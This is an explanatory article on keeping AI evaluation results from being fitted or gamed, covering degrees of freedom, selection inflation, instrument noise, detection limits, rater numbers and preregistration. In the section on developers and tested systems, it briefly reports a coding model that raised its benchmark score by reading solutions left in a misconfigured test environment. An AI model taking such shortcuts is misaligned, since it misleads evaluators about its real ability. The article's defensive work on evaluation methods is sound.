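# Protecting AI evaluations from post-hoc fitting and gaming: preregistration, blind adjudication and instrument limits

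## How evaluation results come to be fitted or gamed

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most published evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They let people compare systems or follow progress over time. Many people have a stake in the scores, because companies use benchmark rankings to choose models, researchers announce records, and funders judge how fast the field is moving. Evaluators can fit a result after the fact by settling some detail of the test once they know how it will affect the score. Developers, or the tested systems themselves, can game a result by raising the score without a matching gain in the ability it is meant to measure.

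### The parts of an evaluation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A working evaluation has more parts than these, and someone has to choose each one.

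| Part | What it is | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions or tasks | Which to include, how many, which to drop as faulty |
| Prompt | The text that presents an item to the model | Wording, worked examples, required answer format |
| Surrounding software ("scaffold" or "harness") | The program that runs the model and gives it tools | Tools, number of turns, length limits, retries |
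| Model access | The route by which the evaluator reaches the model | Model version, hosting company, temperature (how random the output is) |
| Scorer | Whatever marks each answer: a text-matching rule, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or people | Matching rule, judge model, judge's instructions, treatment of refusals |
| Reference labels | The answers that count as correct, usually from human annotators | Who labels, and what happens when they disagree |
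| Metric | The formula that turns marks into one number | Accuracy, win rate, best of several attempts |

An "instrument" is whatever produces the measurement, whether that is a benchmark with its scorer, a model used as judge, a detector or a panel of raters. Exact matching is still the most common scoring method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while 17.1% used a model as judge (some used both). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers have little basis for judging whether a gap between two systems is larger than chance would produce.

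Evaluation results can be fitted or gamed in three separate ways. An evaluator may choose among the options in the right-hand column after seeing the results. A developer may train a model on the test, or select the version that happens to do best on it. A tested system may get marks from the scorer without doing the task.

### Choosing with the results in view

A degree of freedom is a choice that a competent evaluator could defend either way and that can change the result. The idea comes from psychology. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used computer simulations and two real experiments to show how undisclosed flexibility multiplies false positives, which are findings of an effect where none exists. Psychologists conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive in a single test. In the simulation, combining four questionable practices raised that risk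 to about 60%, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021).

The best-known abuse of this freedom is p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, drops below 5%. In hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, a researcher finds a pattern and then writes as though the study had set out to test it. Both practices obscure whether an analysis was confirmatory, meaning the researcher fixed it before seeing the data, or exploratory, meaning the researcher chose it afterwards. Exploratory work is legitimate, and discoveries often come from it, but the usual error rates do not apply to it.

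The problem can arise without either abuse. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that a researcher can run a single analysis, with a hypothesis posited in advance, and still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led them to a different analysis. *Questions about too good to be true* (Gelman, 2014), part of a later exchange about a study involving colours, leaves open whether the study's researchers had been "mining the data". They had been free to decide which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study, and a general hypothesis does not settle such details.

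Suppose an evaluator expects a new AI model to beat an old one on 500 questions. The new model answers 290 correctly and declines to answer 40, while the old one answers 300 correctly and declines none. If refusals count as wrong answers, the new model loses by 58% to 60%. If refusals are excluded, it wins by 63% to 60%. Both rules are defensible, and the evaluator may apply only one and sincerely believe in it. But anyone who reads the transcripts before choosing the rule already knows, at least roughly, which model it will favour.

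### The arithmetic of selection

How much damage selection does depends on how noisy the scores are and how many of them there are to choose from. Take a model whose true accuracy is 60%, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar items. On a test of 500 items its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose an evaluator has ten variants of the set-up, all with the same true accuracy, and reports the best. The expected overstatement is

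expected maximum of K standard normal draws × standard deviation of the noise,

a formula that Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies to developers who submit many variants of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the top scorer. For ten draws the expected maximum is about 1.54, so the reported score will on average be 3.4 points too high: 63.4% for a model worth 60%. With four variants the multiplier is 1.03 and the excess 2.3 points; with sixteen it is 1.77 and the excess 3.9. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

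These figures assume independent errors, as if each variant answered a separately drawn set of questions. Variants normally answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores and gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of scores has an error correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it halves to about 1.7 points.

If an evaluator runs twenty independent significance tests at the 5% level and no effect exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

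On a real leaderboard, the inflation is smaller but still large enough to matter. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the 173 models on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. They drew 5,000 smaller samples of the tasks, ranked all the models on each sample, measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test, and scaled the result to 500 tasks. They estimated that the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than that. The inflation is limited partly because all the models are tested on the same tasks, and partly because only the few models near the top can win by luck. The estimate covers only luck in the sampling of tasks, which would inflate the top score even if every developer did nothing wrong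 and the test were private.

Repeated selection on the same small test can inflate scores substantially. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept the best candidate whenever it beat the current version. Every round used the same selection items, and 600 other items were held out as a check. In the preregistered part of the study, which covered four settings with eight runs each, the final score on the selection items exceeded accuracy on the held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, also preregistered for testing, did no better over whole runs than keeping the best candidate.

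A longer test reduces error from chance in which items were selected, but Messing points out that it does not reduce error from the choice of judge or prompt. In simulations on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Messing built ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt and checked whether they contained the average over a panel of three judges and five prompts. At 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals did, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and one prompt.

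### How far the choices move a score

*Why benchmarking is hard*, a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that the prompt and sampling settings mattered least among the parts of an evaluation it measured, at least on a simple test. Four widely used code libraries each present the same multiple-choice science questions, the GPQA Diamond set, with a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran one open model under different prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant because the set has only 198 questions, and scores from an unchanged implementation also varied within this range.

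On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the scaffold affects scores most. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. For open models, which many companies host, the provider caused the most variation. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The gap may have little to do with the model's knowledge. Some providers cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch AI, which ran this test of providers, marked a question as failed if errors persisted through its retries. In its normal benchmark runs, it clears such errors before reporting a score. The treatment of failed requests is therefore another degree of freedom for evaluators, and a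 very large one in this case.

Changes to how answers are scored can also change the result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) held 500 prompts and two models' answers fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. A version that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions lowered the candidate model's score by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. Rerunning the default instructions unchanged moved the score by about one point, which gives a first, rough indication of the judge's noise. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had five models score texts on three tasks and found that changing only the numbers on the rating scale put roughly 20% of the texts in a different category.

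Choices about how to run and analyse an evaluation multiply into many possible specifications. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number just seen pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications of the same test. The anchoring index is zero when the anchor has no effect and typically falls between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. Across the specifications, it ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

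Some of that spread is surely real, since models and questions may differ, and Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration, not as a verdict on anchoring. The harm comes when a paper reports only a few of the possible configurations. An author could truthfully write that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would take this as a robustness check even if most other selections gave different results. The problem is worse than it was in psychology because each extra condition with human participants requires recruitment, payment and ethical review, whereas another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. The discarded configurations leave no trace in the published paper.

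In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how a researcher's choice of model, prompt and settings can affect conclusions when a model labels the data. They used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when the researcher's choices lead to a wrong conclusion. Unlike in p-hacking, these choices shape the data themselves, before any analysis begins.

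Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. The first figure is less surprising given that there were 90 or more combinations to search. More troubling, a researcher who picked one reasonable configuration in good faith, using the best models tested, would still reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a false positive for 26% of the null hypotheses, compared with 8% for randomly assigned labels, so the model's mistakes must often have correlated with the groups being compared.

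The human labels are a finite sample, so some of the "null" hypotheses may involve real effects. The models also date from the GPT-4o generation. Newer ones probably label more accurately, but Baumann and colleagues found that labelling accuracy explained only a modest part of the risk and that results near the significance threshold were the least reliable.

### Developers and tested systems

In machine learning, the developer of a method is usually also the first to evaluate it, so the same team has both the freedom to choose how the method is tested and a motive to promote it. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the problems that can result, describes 44 practices that fall short of fraud, most of them in three groups.

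Contamination is any influence of the test on the system's development. In one reported example, a single exposure to the programming benchmark HumanEval raised Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score on it from 74.4% to 89.0%. Cherrypicking is choosing seeds, prompts, harnesses or weak competitors after seeing the results. For example, picking the best of 10,000 random seeds yielded a spurious gain of 1.82% on the image benchmark ImageNet. Misreporting includes leaving out error bars and drawing broad claims about "reasoning" from narrow tests.

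The list marks eight of its ten forms of contamination and five of its ten forms of cherrypicking as plausibly accidental, so a suspicious score is weak evidence of bad faith. Leech and colleagues set out to prove that these practices exist, not to measure how common they are. However, Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond match those of independent runs.

Almost everything on the 2024 list is something people do. The list has no entry for a tested system that finds a shortcut through the test itself, a problem that grew as evaluations began to give models tools and a working environment. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench after reading existing solutions in a version history that a misconfigured test environment had left accessible.

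### Matching safeguards to problems

No single safeguard addresses all three problems. Preregistration, a dated and checkable record of the hypotheses, methods and decision rules, fixes the evaluator's analysis choices before the results can influence them. It also makes HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) visible, but it does not help if the model has already seen the answers. Keeping items, scorers and model versions out of reach is the main defence against developers who train or select towards the test and against systems that exploit the scorer, though it does not stop an evaluator from choosing the metric afterwards. Measuring the instrument's noise before the study shows which differences are too small to support a conclusion, which removes much of the opportunity to select chance results and report them as findings. Blind adjudication protects the reference labels,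 because people who settle disputed cases without seeing the automated tool's output cannot drift towards or away from it. Sorting those disputes by whether the instrument could have resolved them keeps an evaluator from claiming noise as a victory or excusing a real error as noise. Checking the finished report against the plan catches choices that changed along the way, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

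## Measuring what the instrument can resolve before the study

An evaluator should measure how much the instrument's readings vary on their own before settling the rest of the plan. The plan will contain gates, which are thresholds, fixed in advance, that a result must pass before the evaluator may draw a stated conclusion, such as "this judge is stable enough to use". Without that measurement, the evaluator would be guessing where to set the thresholds.

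A guessed threshold may be too lax to fail anything. Suppose an evaluator checks a judge on 20 items on Monday and on another 20 on Friday, and accepts it if the two accuracies do not differ significantly. Near 60% accuracy, the scores would have to differ by about 30 points to reach significance, so a judge whose true accuracy had dropped by 10 points would still pass about nine times in ten. The threshold may also be so strict that no available instrument could pass. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, report two research campaigns that ended this way, and recommend a procedure that would have prevented it:

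1. **Pilot.** Give the instrument identical inputs repeatedly to find its noise floor, which is how much its reading varies when nothing has changed. Also measure the gaps between the things it will have to tell apart.
2. **Simulate.** Use the pilot figures to estimate how often a healthy instrument and a degraded one would pass the proposed gate.
3. **Freeze.** Fix the threshold only if the healthy instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%.

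The frozen gate then goes into the registered plan. Zhu and Zhang would have found that neither of their gates was reachable if they had first run a pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of the number they eventually used.

### The noise floor

Which measurements to repeat before a study depends on what will vary in the study itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in a benchmark score into prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs, and data noise, which arises because the benchmark's questions are only one possible sample. Their variances add up to the total variance. Rerunning a benchmark reveals only the prediction noise, so an evaluator has to estimate the data noise from the spread of results across questions. Evaluators who care only about those exact questions can ignore data noise,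 but most want to draw conclusions about an ability.

A model used as a judge adds noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, measured this noise while studying whether techniques for running a model more cheaply make its answers worse. The unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, and a judge rated every answer from 1 to 7. Because the same model produced both sets of answers, the expected difference between their ratings was zero, even if the judge was biased. The measured difference averaged −0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.08), with a standard deviation of 0.94 points across prompts. Kaplan also had the judge rate a fifth of the answers again and found that its inconsistency accounted for only about 8% of the variance in a comparison, so adding prompts would improve precision far more than using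 a more consistent judge.

This "null test" can also reveal faulty error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied it to 40 model configurations, using questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed. Two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate. Readings of an unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a pilot on one server would miss this source of variation in a study that uses several.

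Manufacturers have a standard version of this exercise, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. Several operators measure the same parts several times, and an analyst separates the variation within one operator's readings from the variation between operators and the real differences between parts. The closest equivalent for AI is in a textbook, Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (2025). An evaluator first has several raters score several models on the same items and estimates how much each source contributes to the variance. The reliability of a planned design with nᵢ items and nᵣ raters is then

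G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×item)/nᵢ + σ²(model×rater)/nᵣ + σ²(residual)/(nᵢnᵣ)].

The model×item term covers items that are unusually hard for one model, and the model×rater term covers raters who are unusually harsh on one model. In a simulated example, Truong and Koyejo set the four variances at 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Using 20 items and one rater then gives a reliability of 0.75. Increasing the items to 100 raises it only to 0.77, while using 20 items and three raters raises it to 0.89 with fewer ratings in total.

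### From noise to a detection limit

Analytical chemists faced the same problem in deciding whether a faint signal meant that a substance was present. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts how, in 1968, the radiochemist Lloyd Currie applied eight common definitions of "detection limit" to one radioactivity measurement. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Currie replaced these definitions with ones based on σ, the standard deviation of readings on a blank (a sample containing none of the substance).

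The critical level is the reading above which the analyst declares a detection. If it is set at 1.645σ, a blank has a 5% chance of exceeding it. The detection limit is the true amount that the analyst can expect to detect. It has to be higher than the critical level, because a sample whose true amount equals the critical level would read below it half the time. If the true amount is 3.29σ, twice the critical level, only 5% of readings fall below the critical level.

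These multipliers assume normally distributed errors, a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, noise that is the same with or without a signal, and a blank whose average is well known. If the analyst has to measure the blank alongside the sample, both readings contribute noise and the multipliers rise by a factor of √2, to 2.33 and 4.65. Comparisons between AI models usually resemble the second case, because the baseline model's score is also noisy.

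Practitioners often control false alarms and forget about misses. American Laboratory's *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry* examines three detection limits for chloride, each set by a "3-sigma" rule with a 1% false-alarm rate. The limits had miss rates of 75%, 26% and 40%.

The minimum detectable difference is an evaluation's counterpart to the detection limit. It is the smallest true difference that a study would find with a stated probability. Kaplan's drift study uses the conventional settings, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, which put the minimum detectable difference at 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). For a 95% chance of detection, it is 29% larger. Halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many independent items.

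### A benchmark of 500 items

If two systems each answer about 60% of items correctly, and each is tested on its own sample of 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 3.1 percentage points. If both answer the same 500 items, the difference depends only on the discordant items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. With 20% of items discordant, the standard error is about √(0.20 / 500), or 2.0 points.

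| Design | Standard error | Observed difference needed for significance | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of 500 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Same 500 items, 20% discordant | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |

So neither design can establish a 2-point gap between two models on 500 questions. The discordance rate has to come from a pilot, because the threshold depends heavily on it. The systems would need to differ by 2.8 points at 10% discordance and by 5.5 points at 40%. An evaluator without a pilot can use a rule of thumb that Wang derived from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of one model's own item scores. Here that implies 24% discordance and a threshold of 4.3 points.

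Averaging several answers to each question can lower the threshold further, because it reduces prediction noise, though it leaves data noise unchanged. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one, but only 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages over many answers. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

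Repeated runs are also easy to mistake for extra items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing large files of R code, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. Runs of the same task tended to have similar results. Depending on the model and the outcome, this clustering multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 runs carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent runs. For one model, the minimum detectable difference in a new comparison was 34.9 points. Such a comparison could easily miss an effect of 27.6 points, the size of one the study had estimated for that model, so a null result would not be evidence that the effect was absent.

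### Equivalence bands

Many gates require the evaluator to show equivalence, such as that a judge scores the same way this week as last, or that a cheaper version of a model is as good as the original. A non-significant difference does not establish this, because a small study can miss even a large difference. The evaluator needs an equivalence band, which is a range of differences around zero that are too small to matter for the purpose. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against each edge of the band. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the band.

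Kaplan's study of cheaper inference set the passing band at ±0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the run. A model compressed to 4 bits passed, but versions compressed to 3 bits did not. In the study, about 70 prompts give an interval of ±0.2, 220 give ±0.11, and 1,100 give ±0.05.

The same test works for pass/fail outcomes. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares faster and slower ways of running robot-control models, sorts matched trials into four groups: both methods succeed, only the first succeeds, only the second succeeds, or both fail. The difference in success rate is the number of trials where only the first method succeeds minus the number where only the second does, divided by the total number of trials.

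On the 500-item benchmark with 20% discordance, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points either side of the observed difference. A band of ±3 points would therefore be impossible to pass, even if the two systems had identical scores. To pass with a band of ±5, the observed difference would have to be below 1.7 points, and two truly equal systems would come that close only about 60% of the time. The evaluator would need about 870 items to give them a 90% chance of passing.

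An evaluator who sets the equivalence band after seeing the interval can make nearly any result count as equivalent. Kaplan's drift study used ±5 points as a reference and discloses that this figure was not set before the measurements. It reports how large a change is still possible given each result, so readers can apply their own limit.

### Simulating the gate

A gate's operating characteristic is the relation between an instrument's true quality and its chance of passing the gate. The term comes from industrial acceptance sampling, where inspectors test a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch. Suppose a gate requires an instrument to reproduce at least 99 of 100 earlier readings exactly. If the replays are independent, an instrument with a true reproduction rate of 80% has about a five in a billion chance of passing. An instrument with a true rate of 99% passes only 74%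 of the time. To pass nine times in ten, an instrument would need a true rate of about 99.5%.

With the requirement lowered to 70 of 100, an instrument with a true rate of 80% passes about 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% passes less than 3% of the time. The test separates the two well, but that doesn't make 80% good enough. The evaluator has to base the acceptable rate on the conclusion the study is meant to support. Otherwise, the evaluator could use the pilot to justify lowering the threshold until the available instrument passes. If the conclusion requires 99% and the pilot shows 80%, the evaluator should change the instrument, combine several readings into one measurement, or give up the claim.

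### Two campaigns that failed at the instrument

Zhu and Zhang wanted to test whether one language model could tell, from part of another model's written solution, whether the final answer would be right. They never ran that test, because both of their campaigns stopped at the checks meant to validate the instrument.

In the first campaign's main run, GPT-4o mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. Qwen3.7-Plus, the observer, read a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each solution, and Zhu and Zhang extracted the probability it assigned to the answer being correct. They repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and ranked the four solutions each time. The preregistered gate required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeat rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The median was 0.400, and 29 of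 the 31 usable groups fell below the threshold.

In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions in a single reply. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte, to the same model name. The gate required at least 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

In both runs, every request received a valid reply, and the response metadata that Zhu and Zhang recorded showed no sign of a change. The two campaigns logged 52,988 request attempts, including failed connections and abandoned runs, but the verdicts are based on the 31 groups and the 100 replays.

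The rankings in the first campaign were unreliable even though the probabilities behind them were steady. On repeat measurement, the median probability moved by only 0.0067, well within the 0.03 limit set by a separate check. But the closest two solutions in a typical group differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than the noise, and 12 of 32 groups contained exact ties. The task design produced these near-ties because 78% of the solutions were correct and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions. In the other problems, the solutions did not differ in correctness and could not be ranked by it.

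More sampling would not have enabled the study to pass the gate. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each probability with the average of many yes-or-no answers. With 500 answers per measurement, or 748,000 calls, the median correlation reached only 0.57, and none of 500 simulated studies passed. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't widen the gaps between solutions, so it can't rank two that are exactly tied.

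Repeating identical requests in a pilot also cannot reveal a bias that stays the same each time. In an earlier version of the first campaign, the observer answered "A" or "B", with one letter standing for "correct". When Zhu and Zhang swapped the meanings of the letters, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. In the later version, they asked every question both ways and averaged the results.

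They then ran preregistered follow-ups to find out why the second campaign's replays had changed. Replays agreed 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days, well within the 3-point band they had set, so the overnight wait did not cause the change. A second round over five more days gave nearly the same result, although one day was less stable than the others. Across four providers, median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. On their own server, which ran software designed to keep outputs independent of load, 98.7% of well-formed replies agreed when the server was quiet, but only 89% did under heavy traffic. No set-up they tried would have met the 99% requirement.

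Combining readings could make it possible to require exact agreement between rankings. In a simulation based on measured noise, two merged rankings agreed exactly 98% of the time when each combined five readings, and 99.9% of the time when each combined nine. The evaluator needs to fix the number of readings beforehand and keep all of them, because repeating a request until the answers agree would hide the noise.

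The explanation for the failed rankings is based on one observer model and one family of arithmetic tasks, with candidates that were nearly tied by construction. A judge may rank essays far more consistently when they clearly differ in quality. The second campaign's preregistration was also incomplete. Zhu and Zhang fixed the replay test and its 99% threshold before the replays, but they froze the calibration stage after seeing two development results.

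### One set of replays under three metrics

The 100 replays from the second campaign also show how much a stability figure depends on the metric.

| Metric | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All ten candidates in the same order | 78 of 100 rankings | 0.78 |
| Same candidate in first place | 95 of 100 rankings | 0.95 |
| Each pair of candidates in the same order | 4,436 of 4,500 pairs | 0.986 |

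Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring candidates. Such a swap makes the whole ranking fail under the first metric but affects only one of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten under the third. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the first metric and reported a failure, but someone free to choose a metric after seeing the replays could have reported that the judge was almost perfectly stable.

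Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a metric before the data exist and matching its level of detail to what the conclusion uses. If a study uses only the top-ranked candidate, a stricter test of the full ranking may reject an instrument that is adequate for that study.

### Errors of known size

The noise floor and the gaps in the first campaign came from the observer's own readings. If two solutions receive nearly the same probability, they may be equally good, or the observer may be unable to tell them apart. The evaluator can determine which only by testing the observer on cases whose true difference is known independently.

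Zhu and Zhang built such cases by writing sets of one correct solution and nine with a planted arithmetic slip. In 3,060 comparisons, the judge ranked the correct solution above the faulty one 79% of the time when the slip changed the result by 0.1% to 1%, and 99% of the time when the change was 10% to 100%. This difference arose mostly because different kinds of slip dominated at different sizes. In four of the five kinds, larger errors were no easier to detect. For large off-by-one errors, the judge ranked the correct solution higher only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single detection limit, such as "errors above 1%", would therefore have been misleading.

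Known differences also helped in both of Kaplan's studies. The study of cheaper inference included two shortcuts that had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as before, partly because the new run included harder problems.

The drift study trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice containing a known share of harmful answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the test could detect shifts of about 3 points, yet a copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked no different from one trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same copy's rate of desired answers on the self-interest questions was 30 points lower, well above that mode's minimum detectable difference of about 8 points. A precise test can therefore still miss the change the evaluator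 is looking for, so a pilot should use every setting in which people will run the model.

### How many raters a label needs

The people who supply reference labels need the same scrutiny as a model used as judge. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) surveyed public datasets and found agreement between raters ranging from 0.09 to 0.94, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single rater may be enough when agreement is near the top of that range, but may be nearly useless when it is near the bottom.

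Researchers can use the agreement between raters in a small pilot to calculate how many raters a study needs. If single ratings have reliability ρ, the average of K ratings has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), the Spearman–Brown formula. For *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing by AI models, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran a pilot and settled on 12 raters per drawing. Individual raters agreed weakly on creativity, with a reliability of 0.25, but the average of 12 reached 0.80, as the formula predicts. Three raters would have given about 0.50 and five about 0.63, while a reliability of 0.90 would have taken 27.

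With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget, using real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. They found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Adding items was generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority label, while adding raters was better for testing whether it matches the spread of human opinion. With the right division for the metric, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven datasets and found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items.

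*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), by contrast, reports that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. The data contained only three ratings per document, so this result cannot rule out a benefit from ten or more. It also concerns only how systems rank, which may depend more on covering many documents than on labeling each one precisely.

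Most of these simulations treat each rating as independent, although the same person usually labels many items with the same habits. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who had rated what. On a set of social media comments, the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On a set of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for one measure of the spread of opinion rose from 40 to 100. Those figures are for detecting the large difference created by randomly altering 30% of a model's responses, so comparing models that are closer together would need more.

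### Comparing systems without reference labels

Sometimes there are no reference labels. A Norwegian public agency choosing between language models, for instance, may find no safety benchmark in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for a scorer without such labels, and tries them on a tool in which one model plays the user, a second is the system under test and a third grades the conversation.

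The researchers first checked whether the scorer could detect a difference they had created. They compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. When reliable models served as user and judge, a randomly chosen ordinary model scored higher than an altered one between 89% and 100% of the time. They then compared what influences the scores, and the tested model had the largest effect, with a partial η² (a measure of how much variance a factor explains) of 0.52, against 0.28 for the simulated user and 0.25 for the judge. Finally, they checked how averaging more runs stabilizes the scores. For the ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by an average of 8.3 points out of 100, while a nine-run average differed by 0.9. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the single runs and the sets of nine came from the same ten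 runs.

These checks can catch a bad instrument. The smallest judge rated 44% of severe failures as minor or acceptable when Gautam and colleagues compared it with a much stronger model. Passing the checks is weaker evidence that an instrument is good, because the validation used only eight scenarios and removing a model's refusals creates a much larger difference than an agency is likely to find between two ordinary candidate models. Gautam and colleagues stress that the checks show that scores respond to the tested model's behaviour, but not that a higher score means safer public services in Norway.

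## Writing and registering the plan

Once a pilot has shown which differences the instrument can resolve, the evaluator can write the plan for the main study and register it before any results exist. A usable plan is specific enough that a stranger given it and the raw data would run the same analysis and reach the same verdict. "We will compare the accuracy of the two models" is too vague because it does not specify which version of each model to run, how to treat refusals or how large a difference must be to count.

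A single choice left open in the plan can decide the outcome. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on predicting how far posts spread on social media. With the same data and model specification, accuracy was close to 100% when the task was to predict whether a post would get at least 10 reposts, but the model explained only about 35% of the variation when the task was to predict the number of reposts. Few posts reach 10 reposts, so a model can be right almost every time by answering "no". A researcher who tried both tasks could report only the first and present it as a success.

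### The contents of a plan

The plan starts with the claim, because every other entry depends on it. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, separates a project's purpose from its technical objectives. In its face-recognition example, the purpose is to find out whether a new technique is better than, worse than or no different from a baseline. The objectives then list five accuracy measures, three protected characteristics (race, gender and age) and several conditions, such as lighting and movement. An evaluator with a list that long also has to name the one comparison that will decide the claim, because otherwise there are dozens of chances to find a favourable one.

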